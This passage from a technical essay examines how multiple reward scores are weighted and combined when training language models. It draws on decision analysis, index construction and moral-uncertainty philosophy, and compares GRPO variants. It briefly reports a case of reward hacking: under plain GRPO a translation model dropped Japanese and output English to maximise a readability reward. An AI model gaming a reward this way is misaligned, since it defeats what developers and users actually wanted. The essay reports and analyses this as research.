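The first panel thinks that all four answers are safe enough and that more safety would be a modest bonus. Under its weights, A wins with 0.80, followed by B at 0.71 and C at 0.37. The second panel reads the safety score as the probability that an answer does no harm, so going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the risk. Under its weights, C wins with 0.61, followed by B at 0.59 and A at 0.50. The panels agree about every number in the table. A data-driven rule would give both panels the same weights, so it would misrepresent the values of at least one.

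Each panel can check its weights by looking at the exchange rates they imply. The first panel's exchange rate is 4.7, so a gain of 0.01 in safety should make up for a loss of 0.047 in helpfulness. If the panel wouldn't accept that trade, it can revise its points. Swing weights can also accommodate the fifth answer, which makes the safety swing eight times as long. If a given gain in safety is still worth the same, the first panel gives the longer swing 320 points instead of 40, which changes the weights but keeps the exchange rate at 4.7.

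Swing weighting takes effort. Parnell and Trainor describe how the US Army used it to compare about 100 installations before the base closures of 2005. Three experienced analysts, including Parnell, needed several hours just to define the levels of importance and variation. Parnell and Trainor also find that students say they understand swing weights but then go back to rating importance by intuition. When a group disagrees, they have the people with outlying weights explain their reasons and then hold another vote. They then test whether any remaining disagreement affects the choice, and report that it often doesn't.

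If a point of each reward means the same thing on every prompt, a panel only has to decide once how much a point of one reward is worth in points of another. The developer can then apply that decision to thousands of training prompts, which are too many to convene a panel for each.

### From how scores vary to how much they should count

Decancq and Lugo argue that the distribution of achievements in a society can't by itself determine how much health should count against income. Data-driven weights depend only on that distribution, which is a matter of fact, but how much health should count is a question about what makes a life good. The objection applies David Hume's 1740 argument that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is the case.

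One of their examples is poverty indices that give more weight to rarer deprivations. Desai and Shah (1988) weight each dimension by the share of people who are not deprived in it. If 95% of households own a refrigerator and 60% own a clothes dryer, lacking a refrigerator counts about 1.6 times as much as lacking a dryer. This weighting is right only if lacking something is worse when fewer people lack it. Desai and Shah hold a similar view, that people feel more deprived when most others have what they lack. That may be right, but it is a claim about what matters to people, and the ownership figures don't establish it.

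Standard-deviation weights need a similar premise. In the four-answer example, helpfulness varies about seven times as much as safety, so each point of helpfulness gets about seven times the weight. To justify that weight, a developer has to make an assumption that is implicit in the formula, that a quality is worth more per point when answers differ more on it.

According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to building indices, "weights are essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. This includes weights from statistical models as well as those from experts or opinion polls. The handbook gives the same reason as decision analysts, that in a weighted sum the weights set the rate at which a surplus on one indicator offsets a deficit on another. It adds that giving every indicator the same weight is still a choice of weights.

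The United Nations' Human Development Index shows how odd the resulting rates can be. Its designers gave equal weight to health, education and income because they considered the three equally important. Decancq and Lugo calculate that, in the version of the index used when they wrote, an extra year of life expectancy counted as much as nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium but only $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The index used the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar counted for less in a richer country. This meant that a year of life in Belgium was valued at more than 20 times a year in Côte d'Ivoire, which probably nobody involved would have defended.

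Facts can support a value judgment even if, as Hume held, they don't logically entail it. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes a reply along these lines from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that evidence supports scientific theories in the same way, without entailing them. If a developer learned that answers scoring below 0.85 for safety had led to several poisonings, that would be a good reason to give safety more weight. So the objection to data-driven weights should be that the spread of the scores is the wrong kind of fact to justify them, unless someone can explain why a wider spread makes a quality worth more.

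Decancq and Lugo acknowledge that weights based on values also have a problem, which they call paternalism. People disagree about the good life, so an index will measure some people's lives by values they don't share. They describe choosing weights as trying to avoid both paternalism and Hume's objection. But data-driven weights are paternalistic too, because people who reject the exchange rate that an entropy formula sets are still judged by it and have no one to argue with about it.

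Decancq and Lugo suggest that an analyst can avoid both problems by accepting a wide range of weights and reporting only the comparisons that hold for all of them. Among the four answers, C beats D under any positive weights. But this approach leaves some pairs unranked, and there can be many of them. Decancq and Lugo cite a study by Becker and colleagues (1987) of 329 American metropolitan areas, in which 134 could rank first and 150 could rank last, depending on the weights. Fifty-nine could rank either first or last. To narrow the range enough to train a model, someone would have to rule out some of the weights, which again takes a judgment about what matters.

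### Swapping the labels

Despite the is–ought objection, a supporter could still say that the formulas detect worth indirectly. To test this, suppose the middle column of the four-answer table measures politeness instead of correctness, with the same numbers. Under CRITIC, one point of safety then makes up for about 10 points of politeness. If we then swap the headings "safety" and "politeness" without moving the numbers, CRITIC gives each column the same weight as before, so one point of safety makes up for only about a tenth of a point of politeness.

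The argument has four steps:

1. The formula uses only the numbers in the table, not the column headings.
2. If two columns swap headings, each column keeps its weight, so the exchange rate between the two qualities turns upside down. A rate of 10 becomes 1/10.
3. What a point of safety is worth in terms of politeness doesn't depend on which column it is in.
4. The formula's rate can therefore be right in both cases only if a point of each quality is worth the same. Otherwise it is wrong in at least one case, and the formula cannot detect which.

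The argument applies to any rule that uses only the scores and treats all columns alike, including the spread rules and the first principal component. It also applies to equal weights, which are right in both cases only if a point of one quality is worth as much as a point of the other.

A supporter can reply that nobody swaps headings in practice. The scores under "safety" came from judging safety, and they might reflect its importance. A kitchen scale weighs flour correctly whether or not the flour is labeled, so a formula might measure worth without using the headings. This reply is fair, because the thought experiment doesn't rule out a link between patterns in the scores and worth. But people trust a kitchen scale because someone has tested it against known weights. To test a weighting formula this way, a developer would need judgments of worth from outside the table, and those are the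 preferences the formula was supposed to replace. In the one such comparison described so far, the couple choosing an apartment, four rules gave the lowest weight to the criterion that should have mattered most.

The thought experiment also doesn't affect the more modest use of these formulas to correct for matters of fact. Two identical reward models are duplicates whatever they are called, so a rule for detecting duplicates should ignore their names.

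### Moving the zero point

Mukhametzyanov criticises entropy, CRITIC and standard-deviation weights from within MCDA, and calls it "erroneous" to think that setting weights is purely technical and therefore objective. In an example with eight options, Mukhametzyanov changes one option's score on the first criterion from 85 to 72, which moves it from the top of the range to near the bottom. The scores are about as spread out as before, and the standard-deviation weight stays at 0.21. The entropy weight rises from 0.146 to 0.231 by Mukhametzyanov's figures, though the published scores give 0.196. Either way, it rises considerably because more options now score near the bottom. Mukhametzyanov calls it "very controversial" to assume that such a criterion contains more valuable information.

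Standard-deviation and CRITIC weights depend on how the analyst rescales the scores, as the four-answer example showed. In Mukhametzyanov's example, the standard-deviation weight of the fourth criterion is 0.41 if the analyst divides each score by the total, but 0.18 with min–max rescaling. Mukhametzyanov concludes that the rationality of all these methods is questionable and that there is no criterion for telling which one gives the right weights.

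In these examples, either a score changed or the analyst rescaled the criteria differently. Entropy weights can also change when the answers and the unit of every score stay the same. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.79 from every safety score in the four-answer example. The differences between answers stay the same, so C is still 0.10 points safer than A. For a Bradley–Terry reward, the new scores would describe the raters' choices exactly as well as the old ones, because the zero point is arbitrary. But entropy weighting uses each answer's share of the total. A's share of the safety total falls from 0.235 to 0.042, while C's rises from 0.265 to 0.458. The shares are now much more uneven, so safety gets more weight.

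The table shows the effect of several shifts. The weights come from the shifted scores. The last column applies those weights to the scores rescaled to 0–1, which the shift doesn't affect.

| Subtracted from every safety score | Safety scores of A, B, C and D | Entropy weight of safety | Winner on rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.84, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.004 | A |
| 0.70 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.12 | A |
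| 0.78 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.79 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.49 | C |

A developer can make any of the three serious candidates win by choosing the constant. If the developer applies the weights to the original scores instead, A still wins after a shift of 0.79, because safety varies so little on that scale. But one point of safety then makes up for 1.6 points of helpfulness instead of 0.007, more than 200 times as much as before the shift.

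This problem is specific to entropy weighting. The other rules use standard deviations and correlations, which depend only on the differences between scores, so shifting the zero point doesn't affect them. A developer can also avoid the problem by min–max rescaling the scores before computing entropy weights, which gives safety a weight of 0.29 whatever constant is added. But the weights then depend on the choice to rescale to the interval from 0 to 1. Mukhametzyanov shows that using a different interval, such as 0.2 to 0.7, changes the entropy weights and can change which criterion gets the most weight.

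Mukhametzyanov recommends equal weights in most applications, arguing that they are less subjective. Decancq and Lugo would disagree, since equal weights also set exchange rates. So critics who agree that the formulas don't make weights objective still disagree about what to use instead.

### What the replies rescue

One reply is that a formula can be better than a biased or divided panel, and experts do disagree. *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an exercise in which 42 experts from 10 countries weighted the parts of a poverty assessment tool, and warns that their opinions may differ significantly.

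Bias can be worse than disagreement. Suppose a company's panel consists of staff whose bonuses depend on how much people use the product, and it gives safety a weight of 0.05. Users would have wanted a weight between 0.30 and 0.50. The entropy weight from the rescaled scores, 0.29, is much closer to that range, but the entropy weight from the original scores, 0.004, is even farther from it than the panel's. In both comparisons, users' preferences are the standard for deciding which weight is better.

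The reply is partly right, because nobody can adjust the weights to favour a particular answer if the developer fixes the formula, the rescaling and the comparison set before seeing any scores. This protects against self-interest, which a panel may not do. A lottery would give the same protection, though, so the protection doesn't show that the weights are suitable. It also disappears if the developer chooses the formula after seeing the scores.

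Even a default meant to be neutral depends on how the rewards are scaled. Danielson calls the average of all weights consistent with the available information a natural candidate for a neutral choice. With no information, this average gives every reward the same weight. One point of safety then makes up for one point of helpfulness if the weights apply to the original scores of the four answers, but for seven points if they apply to the rescaled scores. Knowing nothing about people's preferences gives no reason to choose one scale over the other.

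Another reply is to make a weaker claim. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between endorsing a standard and judging how far something meets it. A developer could follow Nagel and claim only that B ranks first *if* CRITIC sets the weights, which is true and contains no value judgment. That is enough for a researcher comparing weighting rules, but not for a developer who trains a model on the ranking, because training makes the model more likely to write answers like B whether or not anyone has endorsed using CRITIC to set the weights.

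Alexandrova rejects Nagel's solution and defends a different kind of objectivity. Alexandrova thinks claims about well-being can't be free of values, because they depend on a view of what well-being is. Researchers may therefore impose values that people have good reason to reject, or not notice that they are relying on values at all. Alexandrova proposes three rules to guard against this. Researchers should make their value assumptions explicit and check whether the result changes under other values that people hold. If it does, they should bring the people affected and experts together to deliberate. A measure that meets these rules is objective in the sense that the public has reason to trust it.

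Alexandrova's main example is the UK's Office for National Statistics. Between 2010 and 2012, it published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing. The final measures included life satisfaction and a sense of meaning as well as life expectancy and education.

A developer could apply the same rules to CRITIC weights. The developer would first publish the exchange rates, including that one point of safety makes up for about 13 points of helpfulness, and then compare the result with the values people hold. The result fails this check because CRITIC ranks B first, while the first panel above would choose A and the second would choose C. The developer would then have to consult the people affected. If they considered the 13-to-1 rate and accepted it, the weights would be objective in Alexandrova's sense.

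This justifies data-driven weights as proposals. A formula can supply a starting point that no participant chose, which people can then examine and change. But the weights get their legitimacy from that scrutiny, and weights suggested by a panel could become legitimate in the same way. Accepting Alexandrova's defence also means giving up the claim that the weights are free of value judgments, since its first rule is to state those judgments. Nor does it save much work. Alexandrova concedes that such deliberation is expensive, hard to organise and uncertain to succeed, and many developers turn to formulas to avoid that kind of work.

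## The case for equal variance as equal say

A developer can accept that every set of weights contains a value judgment and still defend using a formula to set them. On this view, the formula applies the judgment that no reward should have more influence than another without a reason. The fullest defence of this position comes from moral philosophy, because moral theories, like reward models, lack a common unit.

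### Comparing moral theories that share no unit

Suppose someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to score each option under every theory, multiply each score by the person's credence in that theory (how probable they think it is), and choose the option with the highest total. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out that this total only makes sense if the theories' scores share a unit, and often they don't.

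For example, average utilitarianism scores a world by the average well-being of its inhabitants, and total utilitarianism scores it by the sum. If an analyst assumes that the two theories' scores match for worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice about population, because its scores grow with the billions of people affected. If the analyst assumes that the scores match for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost every choice, so in both cases the person's credences in the two theories barely matter.

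To avoid this, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose a principle of equal say, under which theories should have equal influence on a decision if the person deciding has equal credence in them. They suggest, more speculatively, that the same method could combine goods that have no common measure, such as well-being and the environment. Combining rewards is a problem of this kind, with the developer's priorities in place of credences.

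### Why equal range fails

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that every theory's best option should count as equally good and its worst as equally bad. This is min–max rescaling applied to moral theories. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord test the proposal with the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scores range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family.

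Under the ban on lying, almost every option is either permitted or absolutely wrong, so the difference between lying and not lying is the theory's whole range. Under utilitarianism, saving a family of four is worth about one five-billionth of the range. The ban therefore outweighs utilitarianism at 1% credence, and would still do so at 0.000001%.

Rewards can have the same two shapes. A pass-or-fail check that half the answers pass has a standard deviation of half its range. A reward model that gives 98 of 100 answers a middling score, one the top score and one the bottom score has a standard deviation of only 7% of its range. If the two have equal ranges, the check's standard deviation is seven times larger, and the check determines every comparison between typical answers. Standardising makes the standard deviations equal, which gives the check a range of 2 and the reward model a range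 of 14.

Other simple rules equalise the gap between a theory's average option and its best one, or between its average option and its worst one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both rules because each would give different scales to two theories whose scores are mirror images, such as one under which a few options are terrible and one under which a few are wonderful.

### Two arguments for equal variance

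A theory that gives every option the same score has no say in the choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore measure a theory's say by how far its scores are from the nearest list of identical scores.

In the first example, answers A and B have helpfulness scores of 8 and 5. The nearest pair of identical scores is 6.5 and 6.5, at a distance of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. Their safety scores are 3 and 5, and the nearest identical pair is 4 and 4, at a distance of about 1.4. The first distance is 1.5 times the second, and the standard deviations have the same ratio. With n options, the distance is always √n times the standard deviation, so giving every theory the same distance also gives every theory the same variance.

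This argument assumes ordinary straight-line distance, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede is "not obviously correct". They like it because it treats all directions alike. Measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences leads instead to equalising the average distance from the median, and using only the largest difference leads back to equal range. The table applies each version to the four answers scored for helpfulness, correctness and safety, with equal say for all three rewards.

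| How distance is measured | What equal say equalises | Helpfulness that one point of safety makes up for | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Standard deviation | 7.5 points | A |
| Sum of absolute differences | Average distance from the median | 8.3 points | B |
| Largest difference | Range | 7.0 points | A |

The three exchange rates are similar, but A and B are nearly tied, so the choice of distance changes the winner.

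The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one extra vote changes the result of an election. Suppose Sophie's credence in a theory rises very slightly. This could switch her decision from one option to another that scores higher under the theory. The chance of a switch is proportional to d, the difference between the two options' scores under the theory. A switch is also an improvement of d under the theory, so the expected improvement is proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of the theory's scores. A small rise in credence therefore brings the same expected improvement under every theory only if the variances are equal.

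If we count only the chance of changing the decision and not the size of the improvement, equal say means equalising the average of d, the absolute difference between options, instead of the average of d². MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it more natural to count both the chance and the size.

The proof also assumes that developers know nothing about the rest of the sum before they look at the scores, so the rest is as likely to favour one option as any other. Developers usually know more. If correct answers tend to be helpful, the correctness and helpfulness scores tend to favour the same answers, and the chance of tipping the decision no longer depends on d alone.

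MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure that both arguments support. But one of their collaborators writes in a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that "in a certain sense, this work failed", referring to their joint search for a principled way to rescale theories.

### When one theory has less at stake

Equal variance can make a decision matter equally under two theories, even if it hardly matters under one and matters enormously under the other. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if little is at stake under a theory, the sum should reflect that.

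They reply first that, without some limit, a theory that almost nobody believes could determine every decision just because its stakes are enormous. Their example is a near-total ban on lying, which permits a lie only if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the most natural common scale, someone with 0.0001% credence in this theory should refuse to lie even to save billions of people. Their second reply is that some theories may have no common scale. There would then be no fact about which theory has more at stake, and anyone who wants to combine them would have to choose a scale on some other basis. The three disagree about whether equal say could also show how theories really compare.

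The second reply holds only if there is no better comparison. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend equal variance for theories that can't be compared but argue against using it for theories that can. They describe two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. A world with 100 humans scores 100 under both. Adding 800 animals raises the score to 500 under the version that counts animals and leaves it at 100 under the other. The natural way to compare the two is to treat a human life as worth the same under both.

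If the options are these two worlds and an empty one, equal variance makes 100 humans worth only 22 points under the version that includes animals, compared with 100 under the other. So someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to value humans at about a fifth of what they did before.

A developer could run into the same problem by extending a safety reward model to detect a rare but severe harm. Even if the scores for the old harms stay the same, the reward's overall spread grows. Standardising then makes each old harm count for less, although nobody has judged it to be less serious.

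Equal variance is therefore most defensible when the developer knows nothing about how the rewards compare. With safety and helpfulness, the developer usually knows something. In the swing-weighting example, the first panel thought one point of safety made up for 4.7 points of helpfulness, and the second panel's weights imply 17.5. Equal variance sets the rate at 7.5, which matches neither panel's view. That rate may be a fair compromise, but the developer would need the panels' answers to know.

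### Variance voting in trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built equal variance into an AI agent that has to act under several moral theories at once. For each theory i, the agent learns to estimate Qᵢ(s, a), the total score it can expect under that theory after taking action a in situation s. It then picks the action with the highest value of

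sum over i of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ² is the variance of Qᵢ over actions, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. Ecoffet and Lehman, like MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, call this variance voting. The scores determine only σᵢ. The credences come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, so the method still needs judgments from outside the data.

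The agent was trained on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology, as Ecoffet and Lehman model it, counts only harm that the agent causes. Multiplying all the deontological scores by ten changed the agent's choices when it added up the credence-weighted scores, but not when it used variance voting.

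Variance voting also responded to the stakes. As X rose, the agent switched the trolley at lower levels of credence in utilitarianism. This happens because σᵢ is an average over many situations, so a larger X still produces a larger term in the sum. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, redirect the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing was best under utilitarianism and doing nothing was best under deontology. When the credences were similar, the agent redirected the trolley under variance voting, which was a reasonable compromise under both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a method that gives each theory a budget of votes and trains it to use them strategically. Under that method, the agent never chose the compromise, apart from minor artifacts.

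The results were worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a large number of people. This action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but adding it changed many decisions from switching the trolley to doing nothing.

A one-step version of the problem shows why. Suppose the two credences are equal and X varies evenly between 1 and 10. When X is 10, switching is better by 9 points under utilitarianism and worse by 1 point under deontology. Without the doomsday action, the standard deviations are 2.6 and 0.5. Dividing each difference by its theory's standard deviation gives 3.5 for switching and 2 against. With the doomsday action, the standard deviations rise to about 140 and 4.5. The standardised differences shrink to 0.06 for switching and 0.22 against, so the agent lets the trolley hit ten people.

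One reply is to delete any action that is worse than another under every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman answer that even a tiny credence in a third theory that favours doomsday would bring the deleted action back into the calculation. They also cite Arrow's theorem, by which no deterministic voting rule can meet all three of the conditions that no single voter has all the power, that unanimous preferences are always respected, and that options nobody would choose are ignored. Variance voting does not meet the last condition.

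The variance also depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, four options have a variance of 54 under each of two theories. The analyst then splits the last option into two versions that don't differ in any morally relevant way, like flicking a switch to the left or to the right. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal say. *Moral Uncertainty* fixes this by giving each option a size and dividing that size when the option is split. This restores the original variances, but someone has to decide the sizes. In GRPO, the sizes come from the language model's habits, because an answer it writes often appears more often in the group.

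### Equal variance in training

Ichihara and colleagues apply the idea to GRPO, without mentioning moral philosophy. Instead of standardising the total, as plain GRPO does, their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group of answers to a prompt and then adds up the results:

Aᵢ = sum over k of (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

where rₖᵢ is the score of answer i on reward k. Liu and colleagues standardise each reward in the same way in GDPO, and *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) does so too, for the sake of more "balanced optimization".

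Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Their Theorem 1 gives this correlation for plain GRPO, assuming very large groups:

correlation = (σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ × σₖ)

where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xₖ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is just σₖ / σ. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training mostly follows the second.

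Theorem 2 gives the correlation for MO-GRPO:

correlation = (1 + Zₖ) / √(K + Y)

K is the number of rewards, Zₖ is the sum of reward k's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Zₖ. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards.

In the main experiment, Ichihara and colleagues used each method to train three small language models to translate English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimates accuracy, and the other, jReadability, measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. The last column shows how often a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translations to those of the same model before training.

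| Model | Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | Before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
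| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Readability varied more than accuracy, so plain GRPO mostly trained for readability. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its translations was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

Nobody would defend that result, and MO-GRPO avoided it. But the scores alone don't show that MO-GRPO's translations are better, since plain GRPO scored higher on readability with all three models. That judgment comes from GPT-4o-mini, which Ichihara and colleagues chose because it can consider both accuracy and readability. They acknowledge that they did not use human judges. Their evidence that equal variance gave a good balance therefore depends on a separate standard for what a good balance is.

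Some of the gap also came from a faulty reward. When the Llama model translated into Chinese, with a different readability measure, 69% of its outputs after plain GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for writing in the wrong language, and those shares fell to about 1% for both methods. The win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5% for plain GRPO and from 71.7% to 74.0% for MO-GRPO, so equal variance made little difference once the penalty was in place.

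Two other experiments give weaker evidence about whether equal say is right. One is a simulation in which an agent chose between 50 actions using three rewards with very different amounts of noise. MO-GRPO learned faster than plain GRPO, but the same actions were best on average for all three rewards, so the simulation didn't test how to trade one reward off against another.

When Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, the two rewards conflicted. One tended to give higher scores to long answers, while the other gave higher scores to answers close to a reference length. Plain GRPO raised the Qwen model's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome because, in their view, both rewards matter. A developer who cared more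 about the first reward could reasonably prefer plain GRPO's result.

### One prompt at a time or all prompts together

MO-GRPO gives rewards equal variance within each prompt. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such methods narrow, and prefer a broad method that equalises variance over all the decisions someone might face. Under a narrow method, the stakes for a theory can't be higher in one decision than in another. Narrow methods can also recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The following example, adapted from their proof, has three rewards and three answers.

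| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the model samples only two answers at a time. Standardising then gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1 on each reward, however large the difference. B beats A on two of the three rewards, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. Training would therefore reinforce B over A, C over B or A over C, depending on which pair the model sampled. Each answer's original scores add up to 3, so summing them without standardising would produce a tie.

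*Moral Uncertainty* tentatively takes the other side, partly because nobody can know how an option compares with every conceivable option. Developers can get around this by sampling many answers in advance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this for medical questions, fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation from answers the model gives before GRPO training. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed values, taken from an earlier year's translation data. Both this version and MO-GRPO avoided the kind of failure seen with plain GRPO, and MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that each reward needs a reasonable scale but doesn't have to be standardised separately for every prompt. But they warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text, so fixed values can make training unstable.

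### When a reward enters the sum twice

Theorem 2 shows that equal variance doesn't always give equal influence. It gives two rewards equal influence because each has the same correlation with the other. With three or more, influence is equal only if every reward's correlations with the others add up to the same total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence in weighted sums of standardised rewards.

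Among the four answers, helpfulness and correctness are positively correlated with each other, and safety is negatively correlated with both. After standardising, the advantage has a correlation of 0.90 with helpfulness, 0.87 with correctness and −0.44 with safety. Safety has a positive weight and the same variance as the others, but training on these answers would tend to make the model less safe because the other two rewards together outweigh it. A defender of equal say could reply that safety had a fair vote and lost, which is different from having no vote. This reply is reasonable if helpfulness and correctness are separate qualities that both deserve a vote.

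The case for equal variance as equal say is much weaker when two reward models measure the same quality, as with the two identical helpfulness models and the unrelated safety model discussed earlier. By Theorem 2, adding the second helpfulness model lowers safety's correlation with the advantage from 0.71 to 0.45 and raises helpfulness's from 0.71 to 0.89. Helpfulness then has exactly twice the influence of safety, so one standard deviation of helpfulness offsets two of safety.

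Rewards are rarely exact copies of each other, but they often overlap. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven rewards to train models to write code. Four of them check whether the program has valid syntax, compiles, runs and passes every test. A program can't pass any of these checks without passing the ones before it. The paper gives the checks weights ranging from 0.05 for syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. If a developer instead standardised all seven rewards and added them up equally, these four overlapping checks would together have four times the weight of the program's speed.

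Moral philosophers face a similar problem when they divide a theory into variants. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a voting scheme in which a theory's votes are proportional to the square root of its credence. If an agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, utilitarianism wins by √0.6 (0.77) to √0.4 (0.63). If the designer then divides deontology into two variants with 20% each, both of which recommend the same action as before, their combined vote is 2 × √0.2 (0.89) and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by making votes proportional to credence itself, so that the variants together have the same vote as the original theory.

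This solution works because dividing a theory also divides its credence. MO-GRPO has no credences, so each new reward gets a full vote. A developer who replaces one safety model with separate models for privacy, toxicity and dangerous advice triples the number of votes for safety. One proposed fix is whitening, which transforms the rewards so that they are uncorrelated. Another is to give each quality a fixed share of the weight and divide that share among the rewards that measure the quality, but then someone has to decide which rewards belong together and how large each share should be.

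Ichihara and colleagues consider equal weights reasonable when the rewards are meant to be equally important. They caution that equal weights may cause problems when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. They suggest multiplying each standardised reward by a weight that represents preferences or confidence, but leave how to choose those weights to future work.

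## Does a reward's spread show how much it should count?

Equal variance divides each reward by its spread, while standard-deviation weights multiply by it. Two training methods from 2026 differ in the same way. GDPO, by Liu and colleagues, standardises each reward before adding them together, as MO-GRPO does. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues start from the same standardised rewards but multiply each by its standard deviation. They call their method "completely data-driven" and say that higher variance indicates "a stronger learning signal".

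Both methods adapt to the scores, but at most one of them can be measuring how much a reward should count. Whether either does depends on why the scores vary.

### What a large or small spread can mean

Sometimes a large spread only reflects the unit, as when someone counts safety in half-points. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a speech synthesiser with rewards for voice similarity, intelligibility and audio quality. The rewards had different standard deviations, so in a plain weighted sum their contributions "will not follow the intended weights". They divided each reward by its standard deviation and then applied weights of their own. Someone still has to choose the weights, though dividing first makes that easier.

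A large spread can also mean that the answers differ in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of answers scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. If the scale means the same thing in both groups, the gaps in quality are ten times larger in the first. Standardising turns both groups into −1.2, 0 and +1.2. In the paper's experiments, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without division by the standard deviation.

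Noise also spreads scores out. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, its variance is the variance of the quality plus the variance of the error. A standard deviation of 0.5 could come entirely from differences in quality or entirely from error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) warns that when noisy scores lie close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers in a test with a Bradley–Terry style reward, but made little difference when the reward was free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples that minimum error.

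Jiang and colleagues associate noise with low variance and consider their method's suppression of low-variance rewards an advantage. But they concede that noise may also make a badly designed reward vary a lot, and that their method may then give it more weight. A developer can't tell from the standard deviation alone whether a reward is noisy, but can check by scoring the same answers twice or comparing the scores with human ratings.

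Finally, a large spread can mean that the model has half learned a skill. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The standard deviation is then 0.5, compared with only about 0.1 when the model has barely begun to learn the skill (1% success) or has mastered it (99%).

Other methods use different statistics to tell these cases apart. *SAW* (2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and treats a high value as a sign that the model has more to learn. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* multiplies each standardised reward by headroom^γ, where headroom is the share of the maximum score that the model has yet to earn. The table shows the weight each method gives to a standardised pass-or-fail reward before any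 rescaling, assuming the success rate is the same on every prompt.

| Success rate | GDPO | DVAO | SAW | Headroom, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
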